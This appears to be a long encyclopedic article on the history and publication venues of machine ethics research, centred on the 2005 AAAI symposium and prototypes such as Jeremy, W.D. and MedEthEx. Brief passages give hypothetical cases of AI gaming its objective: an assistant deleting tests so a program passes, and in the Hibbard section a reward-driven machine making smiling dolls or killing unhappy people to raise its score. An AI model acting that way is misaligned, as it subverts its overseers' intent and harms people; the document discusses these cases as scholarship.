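# Conferences, journals and special issues that hosted machine ethics research, 2005–2017

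## What machine ethics is, and what kinds of venue an academic field uses

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can be built to behave ethically, and how. Its researchers come mostly from philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). A typical problem is what a care robot should do when a patient refuses a medicine, and how to program the robot to choose well. The first meeting dedicated to the subject was a symposium held in November 2005 by the main American AI society, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For the next dozen years, researchers presented most of their work at small symposia, society conventions and conferences on philosophy and computing, or published it in special issues of journals.

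The organisers of the 2005 symposium defined the subject in an abstract that AAAI still keeps online. They wrote that earlier research on technology and ethics dealt with people's responsible and irresponsible use of technology, and occasionally with how people ought to treat machines. In both cases, only humans reasoned about ethics. Machine ethics would instead concern "the behavior of machines towards human users and other machines". The organisers hoped the work would reveal problems in existing ethical theories and calm worries about autonomous systems. They suggested that machines' lack of an ethical dimension might be behind all fear of machine intelligence. This goes rather far, since people also fear machines for reasons that better machine behaviour would not address, such as losing their jobs.

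Two of those organisers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, later illustrated the distinction with vacuum cleaners in their 2011 anthology, *Machine Ethics*. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner around the room, while a Roomba moves around by itself. If machines are only tools, people are always responsible for using them well. Once a machine acts for long stretches without a person controlling it, nobody can correct each move without giving up the benefit of having the machine, so the Andersons wanted to build ethical principles into it.

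### The neighbouring fields

The symposium's organisers defined machine ethics by contrast with computer ethics, an older subject that covers hacking, software ownership, privacy and similar questions about human conduct. One such question is whether an employee may copy the company's software for a friend, a decision the computer does not make.

Robot ethics, or roboethics, usually means the ethics of designing, using and living with robots, but the term has other senses. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, found at least three subjects under that name: the ethics that engineers build into a robot, the conduct of its designers and users, and the way people treat it. The philosopher James Moor used "robot ethics" and "machine ethics" interchangeably, so a title alone does not reliably show what an author is studying. A demonstration video that Anderson and Anderson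 describe illustrates the difference between the two. A small robot reminds a woman to take her medicine, asks to see her empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of the pills, while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. Whether the family should watch her like this is a question of robot ethics, and whether the robot should lecture a competent adult is a question of machine ethics.

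AI ethics is broader still, covering how people should build, use and govern AI. If a bank uses an AI system trained on biased data to recommend loans, that is a problem in AI ethics even if nobody ever thought of giving the system principles of its own. In *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a later special issue, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe the study of human conduct towards robots and AI as a far larger branch than machine ethics. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings.

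AI alignment, a label that came into common use years after 2005, is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. If a programmer tells an AI assistant to make a program pass its tests and the assistant deletes the tests, that is a failure of alignment. AAAI's current call for alignment papers lists topics such as scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Alignment overlaps heavily with machine ethics, but an assistant that faithfully helps a burglar is doing what its user intends, and few people would call it ethical. In *Machine Ethics*, TerminalAwareness, a contributor to the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers), described machine ethics as the attempt to understand how to create machines that consider the moral implications of their actions and act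 accordingly.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Nearly any device might count as an "ethical machine" under some definition. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006), a four-page article in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, sorted the term's possible meanings into a scheme that people in the field still use.

An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's 2009 popular version of his classification, gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A more serious example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

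An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often limits the daily withdrawal. It handles money honestly because its designers planned for that, and it does no ethical reasoning of its own.

An *explicit ethical agent* is a machine that itself works out what to do from ethical principles or information. Moor compared this to computer chess. A chess program represents the position, lists the legal moves and rates each by how well it serves the goal of checkmate. Similarly, an explicit ethical agent would represent the situation, list the available actions and rate them by some ethical theory. Moor's hypothetical example was a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first.

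A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements in a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor also allowed for implicit *unethical* agents, such as a home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam, so "ethical" in these labels is not always praise.

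Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and to settle for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". The Andersons agreed with this goal, though Susan Leigh Anderson thought Moor had missed the main reason for it, which was that a machine with explicit principles can justify what it did, and people will want a justification before they trust it. Other contributors to their anthology disliked the goal because they did not want machines making ethical decisions.

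The line between implicit and explicit agents is not always clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, granted that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree. A neural network that has learned good behaviour from examples, without any written principles, seems to fall between the two. Winfield and colleagues had similar trouble classifying a real robot that declines an instruction if it reasons that obeying would harm it. They call it implicit because its makers designed it only to avoid bad outcomes for itself, but add that it does so by reasoning about obligation and permissibility, which sounds much like an explicit agent. The ambition to build explicit agents matters more to the field's history than the exact line, because it required philosophers to supply the principles and engineers to build the machine, and those two groups publish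 in different places.

### Symposia, workshops, conferences and journals

Venues differ in how hard it is to get in, and in what is left afterwards for other people to find and cite.

A symposium is a small meeting on one theme, often part of a larger series. AAAI's *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026) is typical, with several symposia running side by side in one hotel for two and a half days, each with some 40 to 75 people. Review is light. In its call for the spring series of 2025, AAAI welcomed speculative and unfinished work, and let the chairs of each symposium pick most participants from abstracts or statements of interest. Things were much the same when machine ethics began. In AAAI's *Call for Papers*, the organisers of a sister symposium in 2005, on AI in eldercare, asked for papers of up to eight pages or short papers of up to four, and people without a paper could send one page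 saying why they wanted to come. The 2025 call also says that AAAI turns away topics that already have a yearly conference or workshop, because the series exists for emerging communities. Under such a rule, a new field can start in the series but has to meet elsewhere once it has a yearly conference or workshop of its own.

The papers can nonetheless remain available for years. AAAI still lists the 2005 machine ethics papers individually in a technical report. For its 2026 symposia, AAAI registers each paper with a DOI, a permanent identifier, and adds the descriptive data that search services use. Practice was looser in between. For example, the organisers of one AAAI symposium in 2018 planned to put their proceedings on a preprint server and consider the best papers for a journal.

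A workshop is shorter and is attached to a large conference, usually for a day at its end. In its call for workshop proposals, AAAI (2026) expects 25 to 65 participants and leaves selection to the organisers. AAAI no longer issues technical reports for its workshops and does not put workshop papers in its digital library, so organisers who want a record must find another publisher. Reviewing can still be rigorous. The *Submission Guidelines* of one AAAI workshop specify three reviewers for every paper and double-blind review, but no formal proceedings. Someone assessing an author's record years later may find little more than a link to a preprint.

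Computer scientists make their careers in the main tracks of conferences. AAAI currently gets two reviews of every paper, rejects some, then gets further reviews of the rest and lets their authors reply before it decides. AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 main-track submissions for its January 2026 conference. The proceedings fill 48 numbered issues and carry the serial numbers that libraries and databases use, so anything in them is easy to find.

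A society convention works more like a group of symposia than a single conference. In 2012 the British AI society, AISB, and the International Association for Computing and Philosophy held a joint congress in honour of Alan Turing. *The Machine Question*, on AI and moral responsibility, was one of three symposia in its ethics track. Each symposium had its own organisers. The strictness of review at a convention therefore depends on who organises each symposium, and the society's proceedings are often harder to find in databases than those of a big conference.

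Special issues and edited volumes do not require a meeting, though many grow out of one. For a special issue, guest editors gather papers on one theme and the journal publishes them under its own name. These papers normally go through the journal's refereeing and appear in the same indexes as other articles, and hiring committees usually count them as journal articles. An edited volume is a book of chapters by different authors, such as the Andersons' *Machine Ethics*. The editors choose the contributors, and review varies by press. Libraries keep the book for decades, but databases tend to cover single chapters less well than articles. Philosophers give a chapter some credit, generally less than an article in a good journal, and computer scientists give it less than a main-track paper.

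### Why the two disciplines count differently

In most disciplines, publishing means publishing in journals. Computer science is the exception, and computer scientists have had to explain this to their colleagues for decades. By 1999, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, was telling universities in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* that counting only journal papers ignores significant evidence of achievement, since the field prefers conferences. The current version, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* by Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), puts conference papers on a par with journal papers or above them, and notes that acceptance rates can be below 20%. Swarthmore's computer science department sends that document to the college's tenure committee with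 each candidate's file, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

*Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why computer scientists publish at conferences. Industry likes to see a year's best results in one place over a few days, researchers get quick feedback and meet collaborators, and authors know when they will hear back because conferences have fixed deadlines. Tapolcai and colleagues have a stake in this, since they are computer scientists asking Hungarian committees to credit conference papers, but they can point to a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field in which conference publications play a central role.

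Their scoring scheme can also give small venues very little weight. A paper at a conference in the top class of the CORE ranking, an Australian-based list of computing conferences, scores 1. A paper in the next class down scores a third, and one at an unranked conference scores a fifteenth. When they classify papers by this ranking, they exclude all workshops, even those at top conferences. Although the order of merit is old, the weights are their own rough estimates, made long after the period in question, and are not exact values for 2005.

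Philosophers make little use of this system. They commonly give a talk accepted on the basis of an abstract, use the objections to revise the argument, and then spend months or years getting it past a journal's anonymous referees. Getting a job depends on the published articles rather than the talks. Journal review is slow, but it suits work in which the argument is the whole result and a referee may want to contest every step.

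Machine ethics researchers who wrote with a partner from the other discipline had to choose whose career the paper would help. A symposium paper did little for either career, but it was one of the few things both could produce, and both would find an audience at the symposium. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that some branches of computing have since adopted, in which papers go through journal review before being presented at a conference. This allows researchers from fields that require journal articles to take part.

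### When a subject becomes a field

The philosopher Marcello Guarini, introducing a special issue of the journal *Topoi*, named two marks of a new field of research. Scholars cite and build on each other's work in a shared body of literature, and whole conferences, or sessions of conferences, are devoted to the subject. Meetings are easier to achieve, since a few determined organisers can arrange one before there is much to discuss. Citation takes longer and is better evidence, though a small circle whose members cite only each other would also meet this standard.

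Some meetings took place before 2005. In 2002 George Lasker, organiser of the International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany, invited Iva Smit to chair a workshop there on cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making in humans and in AI. Wendell Wallach co-chaired it with Smit in several later years, and participants over time included Colin Allen, Bernard Stahl, Michael and Susan Anderson, Steve Torrance, Miranda Mowbray and Nick Bostrom. In Sanremo in 2004, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio chaired the first international symposium on roboethics, where roboticists met philosophers, lawyers and social scientists.

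## The AAAI symposium of November 2005

The meetings in Baden-Baden and Sanremo had wider subjects than machine ethics. In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen contributed "Towards Machine Ethics" to an AAAI workshop in San Jose on organisations of software agents. A year later, the three chaired a symposium on machine ethics.

The symposium ran from Friday 4 to Sunday 6 November 2005 at the Hyatt Regency Crystal City in Arlington, Virginia. AAAI held seven other symposia there that weekend, on topics such as machines for eldercare and programs that can explain their own output. The machine ethics chairs wanted people from many disciplines to agree on common goals for the subject and on the research needed to reach them.

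AAAI published the proceedings as technical report FS-05-06, which contains nineteen papers and a preface. The report includes Moor's classification of ethical agents, a project for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and a discussion of the legal status of a nonbiological machine. Several contributors also took part in the Baden-Baden workshops over the years.

Others came from outside that circle. Rzepka and Araki were computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan who worked on conversational programs. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), they wrote that they had never had a chance to try their ideas on machine ethics researchers. They had read Bentham, Mill and Ross because the 2004 workshop paper mentioned them, and found that they had been using similar theories without knowing it.

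Wallach, Allen and Smit divided the possible methods into top-down and bottom-up. In a top-down method, the designers start from an ethical theory and turn it into a procedure that a computer can follow. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns its standards from examples or experience. Most of the proposals at Arlington leaned one way or the other, and the chairs' paper described a purely top-down program.

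### Jeremy

The Andersons and Armen brought two prototypes, each based on a different ethical theory. They named the simpler one Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who thought of ethics as a kind of arithmetic. Jeremy follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

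Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how Jeremy works. The user types in a possible action and the name of a person it would affect. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", which the program turns into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The user also says whether that outcome is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely, and the program turns this into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. After the user has done this for every person and every action, Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products:

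net pleasure of an action = sum, over the people affected, of (amount of pleasure × likelihood)

It recommends the action with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

Suppose Dana has promised to help Lee move a sofa on Saturday, and then a cousin offers to take Dana to a concert. Dana might enter these estimates:

| Person affected | Dana keeps the promise | Dana goes to the concert |
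|---|---|---|
| Lee | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Dana | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| The cousin | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Net pleasure | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Jeremy would recommend that Dana go to the concert. But if Dana had thought the cousin "not very likely" to enjoy the evening, the cousin's 1.0 would drop to 0.4, the concert would score 0.4 in total, and Jeremy would recommend moving the sofa. The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are rough guesses, and changing one guess by a single step on its scale can reverse the recommendation.

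Bentham also wanted to count how long a pleasure lasts. Jeremy's input screen has no field for duration, so users have to include it in their estimate of the amount. The scale is also limited. Nobody can contribute less than −1.6, so the program would let one person suffer agony if it greatly amused two others, who could contribute 3.2 between them. A utilitarian could reply that agony is far more than twice as bad as a mild annoyance, and that a better scale would reflect this.

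Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly where people estimate, favour nobody, and consider every available action. They objected to the theory itself, and a finer scale would not resolve their objection. Most ethicists believe that the theory permits violations of individual rights whenever they produce a higher total, for example killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

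### W.D. and the conflict of duties

The second prototype, W.D., took its name and its theory from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century. Ross thought that people have several duties at once. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it in the particular case. He listed seven:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements
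- reparation, or making amends for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing the most good
- nonmaleficence, or doing the least harm
- self-improvement, or developing one's own abilities

The list of duties works better than Jeremy in some cases. Dana's promise to Lee now matters in itself, not only because breaking it would disappoint Lee. Doing good and avoiding harm are separate duties, and the duty to avoid harm is stronger, which explains why most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five.

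Ross gave no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties and told people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the most important one. They also thought that without a procedure the theory could fail all four of their requirements, because it could make the same action both right and wrong, leave a dilemma unresolved, give no practical guidance, and allow actions that ethicists would condemn.

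One obvious remedy is to give each duty a weight. Suppose we score Dana's options from −2 to 2. Keeping the promise gets 1 for fidelity and 1 for beneficence, while going to the concert gets −1 for fidelity and 2 for beneficence. If the duties have equal weight, keeping the promise wins by 2 to 1. If beneficence weighs more than twice as much as fidelity, the concert wins. The result therefore depends on the weights, which Ross didn't supply.

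Susan Leigh Anderson's symposium paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, suggested that a machine might learn the missing procedure by generalising from ethicists' answers to particular cases. By 2006 the team had decided that simple weights could not express how the duties relate to each other, and had turned to learning logical rules. I think this was right in at least one respect, because the importance of a promise may depend on which other duties are at stake, and a fixed weight cannot capture that.

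*Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a later interview, discusses what a machine should do if two duties are so evenly matched that it could deliberate forever. Michael Anderson said it could pick either one when time ran out, and recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying privately that "ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

### Rules, proofs and precedents

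Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed a stricter top-down method. Its central rule, stated in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), is that a robot may perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. People first choose an ethical code. Logicians then express it in a deontic logic, a formal language with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and programmers build software that can find proofs in that language.

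A hospital robot, for instance, would switch off a ventilator only if it could prove from the hospital's code and the facts about the patient that this was permissible. People could inspect each proof afterwards. But a proof could still lead to the wrong action if the code or the facts were wrong, for example if the robot had misidentified which patient had died. Doing nothing can also cause harm, so the code has to specify when the robot must act.

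Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, considered a reading of Kant on which a machine would test the maxim behind an action, meaning the general policy the agent is following. If the policy contradicts itself once everyone adopts it, the action is forbidden. Kant's example was borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and they would no longer secure loans. Powers suggested adding further maxims and supporting rules to strengthen the test. These additions matter because a consistency test alone depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. "I will lie to get money" may fail, while "I will lie to get money on the first Tuesday after my fortieth birthday" passes because so few people could ever act on it.

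Bruce McLaren's programs Truth-Teller and SIROCCO reason about ethics from cases. Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and describes their important similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes one dilemma and retrieves earlier cases and principles that may bear on it. Both resemble casuistry, the old practice of settling a moral question by comparing it with cases that people already agree on. McLaren planned to use one of them in a program for teaching ethics.

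Neither of McLaren's programs makes the decision for the user, which reflects a disagreement about the field's purpose. Susan Leigh Anderson held that its ultimate goal was a machine that follows ethical principles itself. Her test for such a machine was whether it could judge a dilemma that nobody had given it before. She noted that McLaren most likely disagreed with this goal. For a teacher, a program that sets out the relevant precedents and leaves the verdict to the student may well be the better tool.

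### Learning from examples and from the web

Guarini, who was interested in the philosophical dispute between generalists and particularists, trained neural networks to classify moral cases. Generalists think that moral judgement depends on principles. Particularists think it can do without them, because a feature that counts against one action may count in favour of another. A network that learns to classify cases correctly without being given a principle seems to support particularism.

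Guarini also looked at how people revise their judgements by contrasting cases. If two cases differ in only one respect and we judge them differently, we have to say why that respect matters, and the answer tends to sound like a principle. He concluded that particularists may have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the role of certain kinds of principle.

Rzepka and Araki wanted a robot to learn from the public. They pointed out that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, much as they speak without studying grammar. Asimov's rule against harming humans was of little use to a kitchen robot that did not understand the word "harm". Their program therefore searched Japanese web pages to find out what people usually do, what tends to happen next and how people feel about it.

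One of its measures, Positiveness, compares how often people write that they like or love something with how often they write that they dislike or hate it. The stronger words count 1.3 times as much. Suppose the program finds 100 likes, 50 loves, 40 dislikes and 10 hates for cold beer. The positive side comes to 165 and the negative side to 53, a ratio of about 3.1. Warm beer, with 20 likes, 10 loves, 60 dislikes and 20 hates, gets about 0.4. (Rzepka and Araki printed the formula with the dislikes on top, which would make warm beer the winner. They treat a low score as bad, so they presumably meant it the other way up.)

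A second measure, Usualness, treats a combination of words that never occurs on the web as a sign of something abnormal. The program also looks for typical sequences of events, so that "escaping", a neutral word by itself, becomes negative during a robbery. Rzepka and Araki planned to test this in a simulated flat, where a robot alone at home would have to deal with fires and intruders. They expected it to call the emergency services, but also wondered whether it might be too frightened to act, as many people are.

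They called the method a safety valve because common behaviour is mostly harmless. By their count, the web held about 41 times as much information on what to do about a cut finger as on what to do when ruling the world, so a robot could ignore ideas that hardly anyone writes about. The same filter might make it ignore a rare emergency. Majorities can also be wrong about more serious things than the height of Mount Everest, which was their example of a harmless common error. A robot trained this way in a slave-owning society, for instance, would have learned to return runaways.

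Susan Leigh Anderson used slavery to make a similar point against relativism, the view that each person's or society's moral beliefs are correct for them. If relativism were true, nobody could criticise another society or say that their own had improved. In the 2021 interview she still argued against copying people, because humans are prone to unethical behaviour and designers can do better than to reproduce it. Rzepka and Araki had raised the opposite worry, asking whether machines might be safer imitating millions of people than obeying rules chosen by a few.

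### Doubts about moral machines

Some philosophers at the symposium asked whether a machine could be a moral agent. Steve Torrance examined the position that only organisms, natural or artificial, can have moral status in their own right. In its main form, this position rests on sentience, the capacity to feel. If only sentient beings can deserve moral concern or blame, and only organisms are sentient, then a robot cannot be a full moral agent, even if it always chooses well.

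People could still build Jeremy if the argument is right, because multiplying and adding require no feelings. But the argument does affect what they may say about the result and whom they should blame when it goes wrong. Its weak point is the claim that only organisms can be sentient. In a later version of the paper, Torrance said that the organic view might be incorrect but deserved to be taken seriously.

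Christopher Grau took his questions from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. In one scene, a robot can save only one of two drowning people. It rescues a detective instead of a young girl because he is more likely to survive, and he never forgives it. Jeremy would reason in much the same way. In a later draft, *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Grau (2009) used the film's plot to examine whether utilitarian robots are feasible and what responsibilities people take on by creating ethical robots. At Arlington, he had also suggested that robots might need one ethics for dealing with each other and another for dealing with people.

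The best-known answer to the symposium's question, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, also came from science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Susan Leigh Anderson argued that Asimov rejected the laws in his story "The Bicentennial Man". Its hero, Andrew, is a robot with artistic talent who wins his freedom in court. Bullies order him to take himself apart. The second law requires him to obey, and he cannot resist without breaking the first, so only the arrival of a human friend saves him.

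Anderson reasoned that if a robot like Andrew has moral standing, laws that make him a slave are immoral. She thought the laws were unsatisfactory even for a robot without moral standing, explaining in the 2021 interview that people who get used to abusing humanlike machines may find it easier to abuse humans. She also objected to the fixed ranking of the laws because it makes the top duty absolute, whereas Ross allowed any duty to give way to a stronger one.

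These questions gave her a reason to build ethical advisers before autonomous machines. Advisers had practical advantages: they could start with a narrow range of cases, the public would accept them more easily, their users could supply the facts, and they could leave dilemmas on which experts disagree to those users. But she thought a better reason was that an adviser only has to consider the people in the dilemma, whereas for a machine that acts on an ethical theory, someone must also decide whether the machine itself counts.

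### Bill Hibbard's complaint

The organisers turned down a paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had presented at an earlier AAAI symposium. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) predicted that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. This would put everyone out of work at a time when machines could make everyone rich. It would also end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence that he believed had helped societies move towards equality.

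Hibbard wanted designers to give such machines one overriding aim, the long-term happiness of all humans. The machines would learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring a reward, with human happiness as the reward. As a safeguard, machines should give priority to the least happy people, so that a majority could not oppress a minority. They should also keep counting people who have died as maximally unhappy, because otherwise a machine could raise its score by killing unhappy people.

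Critics had told Hibbard online that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. He thought this absurd because a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than we do. This does not quite answer the objection, since a machine could recognise that a doll is not a person and still make dolls if its reward depended only on smiles.

The paper dealt equally with politics and design. Hibbard called for a broad public movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, supported by public research funding and international treaties. He compared this movement to those for consumer safety and the control of nuclear weapons.

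According to Hibbard's *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, the organisers rejected his paper and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead. He blamed a poor reviewing process and criticised the technical report for two omissions. One was reinforcement learning, which he considered the essence of intelligence. Every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, he wrote, and an intelligent machine's experience would be liable to override ethical rules written in logic. The other was the effect of intelligent machines on society, including mass unemployment. Bringsjord had discussed the computer scientist Bill Joy's warnings about dangerous technologies, but only to rebut them. Hibbard knew of at least one other rejected paper on these practical dangers, by a well-known AI ethics writer he did not name.

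Hibbard's description of the papers is not entirely accurate. Rzepka and Araki counted words on the web, and the program Jeremy does arithmetic. But none of the nineteen titles mentions reinforcement learning, unemployment or regulation, so his general complaint about the gaps has some support. His technical argument is harder to settle. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted every action to pass a proof check, which a robot cannot override simply by learning something new. But in a learning machine, the facts used in the proof would come from the model of the world that Hibbard was worried about.

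Only Hibbard's side of the dispute over the reviews is public, and a rejection can have many causes. Michael Anderson said in the 2021 interview that when he and Susan Leigh Anderson began, most people regarded machine ethics as science fiction and expected it to remain so. The Andersons therefore deliberately limited their research to "immediate, pragmatic concerns", hoping to convince some of these people that the need was real. He was talking about their own research and did not mention the selection of papers for Arlington. Still, organisers with that strategy had little reason to feature a paper on superintelligence and the end of work.

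The strategy had a drawback, which Anderson partly acknowledged. He said it remained to be seen whether superintelligence would also turn from fiction into fact. If it did, and people had given little thought to how such machines should treat them, people would probably have little say in the matter. He was also pessimistic about deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, because it uses unvetted data to produce systems that nobody can readily inspect. He found it hard to see how anyone could guarantee that such systems would behave ethically.

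### The organisers' report

In 2007 the Andersons published a ten-page summary and evaluation of the symposium in the journal *Minds and Machines*, with support from the US National Science Foundation. They described machine ethics as an emerging field whose nature still needed clarifying, and said its ultimate goal was to create an ethical machine. Susan Leigh Anderson had taken the same position at Arlington, and it was a more ambitious goal than McLaren had set for his programs.

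The Andersons also thought cultural relativism was mistaken and rejected it as a basis for the work. They noted that a relativist would only have to compute which action the majority in the machine's society considers correct, which is close to what Rzepka and Araki had proposed.

At the symposium, Moor distinguished one more sense of machine ethics than he kept in his published classification, where he merged the last two senses. The Andersons guessed that he dropped a category because it is controversial whether machines that humans develop can ever be truly autonomous.

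## The first special issues and the 2011 anthology

In July/August 2006, after the Arlington symposium, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson edited a special issue on machine ethics for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, the magazine in which Moor published his classification of ethical agents. They wrote the introduction, and contributors to the symposium wrote the eight articles. Moor, Guarini, McLaren, Powers and Grau wrote one each. The other three were by the Andersons and Armen; Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello; and Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit.

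In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) thank the magazine's anonymous referees as well as the Andersons, so at least their article had gone through outside review. Researchers whose work had appeared in a technical report could now list an article in an indexed magazine. The articles were short, though, with Moor's and Grau's running to four pages each. Some of the Arlington work had no follow-up in the issue, including Rzepka and Araki's plan to learn ethics from the web and Torrance's doubts about machines as moral agents.

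The contributors disagreed about how much moral consensus machine ethics could rely on. Anderson and Anderson (2006), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, expected experts in ethics to keep moving towards consensus on how to behave in dilemmas, and gave machine ethics the task of codifying what the experts had worked out. Allen and colleagues saw considerable disagreement about moral matters and asked how a machine could accommodate it. If experts do not converge, somebody has to choose whose morality a machine follows. In the 2011 anthology, the Andersons proposed keeping autonomous machines out of areas where ethicists disagree.

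### Top-down and bottom-up methods

*Why Machine Ethics?* starts from the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley must either let it kill five workers or steer it onto a branch line where it will kill one. Driverless trains already ran at airports and on some city lines, and Allen and colleagues thought that a more complicated network would make such dilemmas more likely. They also described a drive Allen had made from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked it. Little was at stake in that purchase, but the same kind of system might one day refuse somebody an operation.

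Allen and colleagues saw two difficulties with the top-down method, in which designers program an ethical theory into the machine. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and some can't be computed in full because an action's consequences have no obvious end. A utilitarian train controller would have to follow the effects of each death through families, employers and descendants, and couldn't finish before the train arrived. People can't finish that calculation either, so Allen and colleagues asked how such a theory could guide human beings.

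With the bottom-up method, designers could let a machine learn much as children do, or use genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep those that do best and vary them again. Designers then don't have to choose a moral theory in advance. But as Allen and colleagues pointed out, growing up does not reliably turn humans into moral adults, so a similar process may not work reliably for machines.

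They also considered how to tell whether either method had worked. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had earlier proposed a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance would predict. The three noticed that matching ordinary human conduct may be too low a standard. A machine could also fail because it behaved noticeably better than people.

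### MedEthEx

The Andersons and Armen presented MedEthEx in their own article in the issue. It combines the two methods by taking its list of duties top-down from a theory and learning bottom-up how to settle conflicts between those duties. They had first described the system in November 2005, at the symposium on AI in eldercare that AAAI held alongside their own symposium.

MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

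The earlier prototype, W.D., had used Ross's seven duties. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took a shorter list from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They used three of its four duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy) and left out justice. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other areas.

The program gives each action a score for each duty. For avoiding harm, −2 means the action will probably let the patient suffer severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for doing good also run from −2 to +2 and measure the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and is free enough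 of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), given three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The team gave the program the answers to four of them, based on the judgements of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of Susan Leigh Anderson. Each group of scores in this table lists harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

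| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
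| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program then used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from true and false examples of a relation, in this case "this action is ethically preferable to that one". Each verdict in the table supplied a true example, and swapping the two actions produced a false one. The program started with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which fit all the examples, true and false. It then added conditions until the rule fit every true example and no false one.

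The conditions concern differences between scores. Let H, G and A be one action's scores for harm, good and autonomy minus the other action's. MedEthEx learned to prefer an action if at least one of these lines is true:

- A is at least 3
- H is at least −1, G is at least −3 and A is at least −1
- H is at least 1 and A is at least −2
- G is at least 3 and A is at least −2

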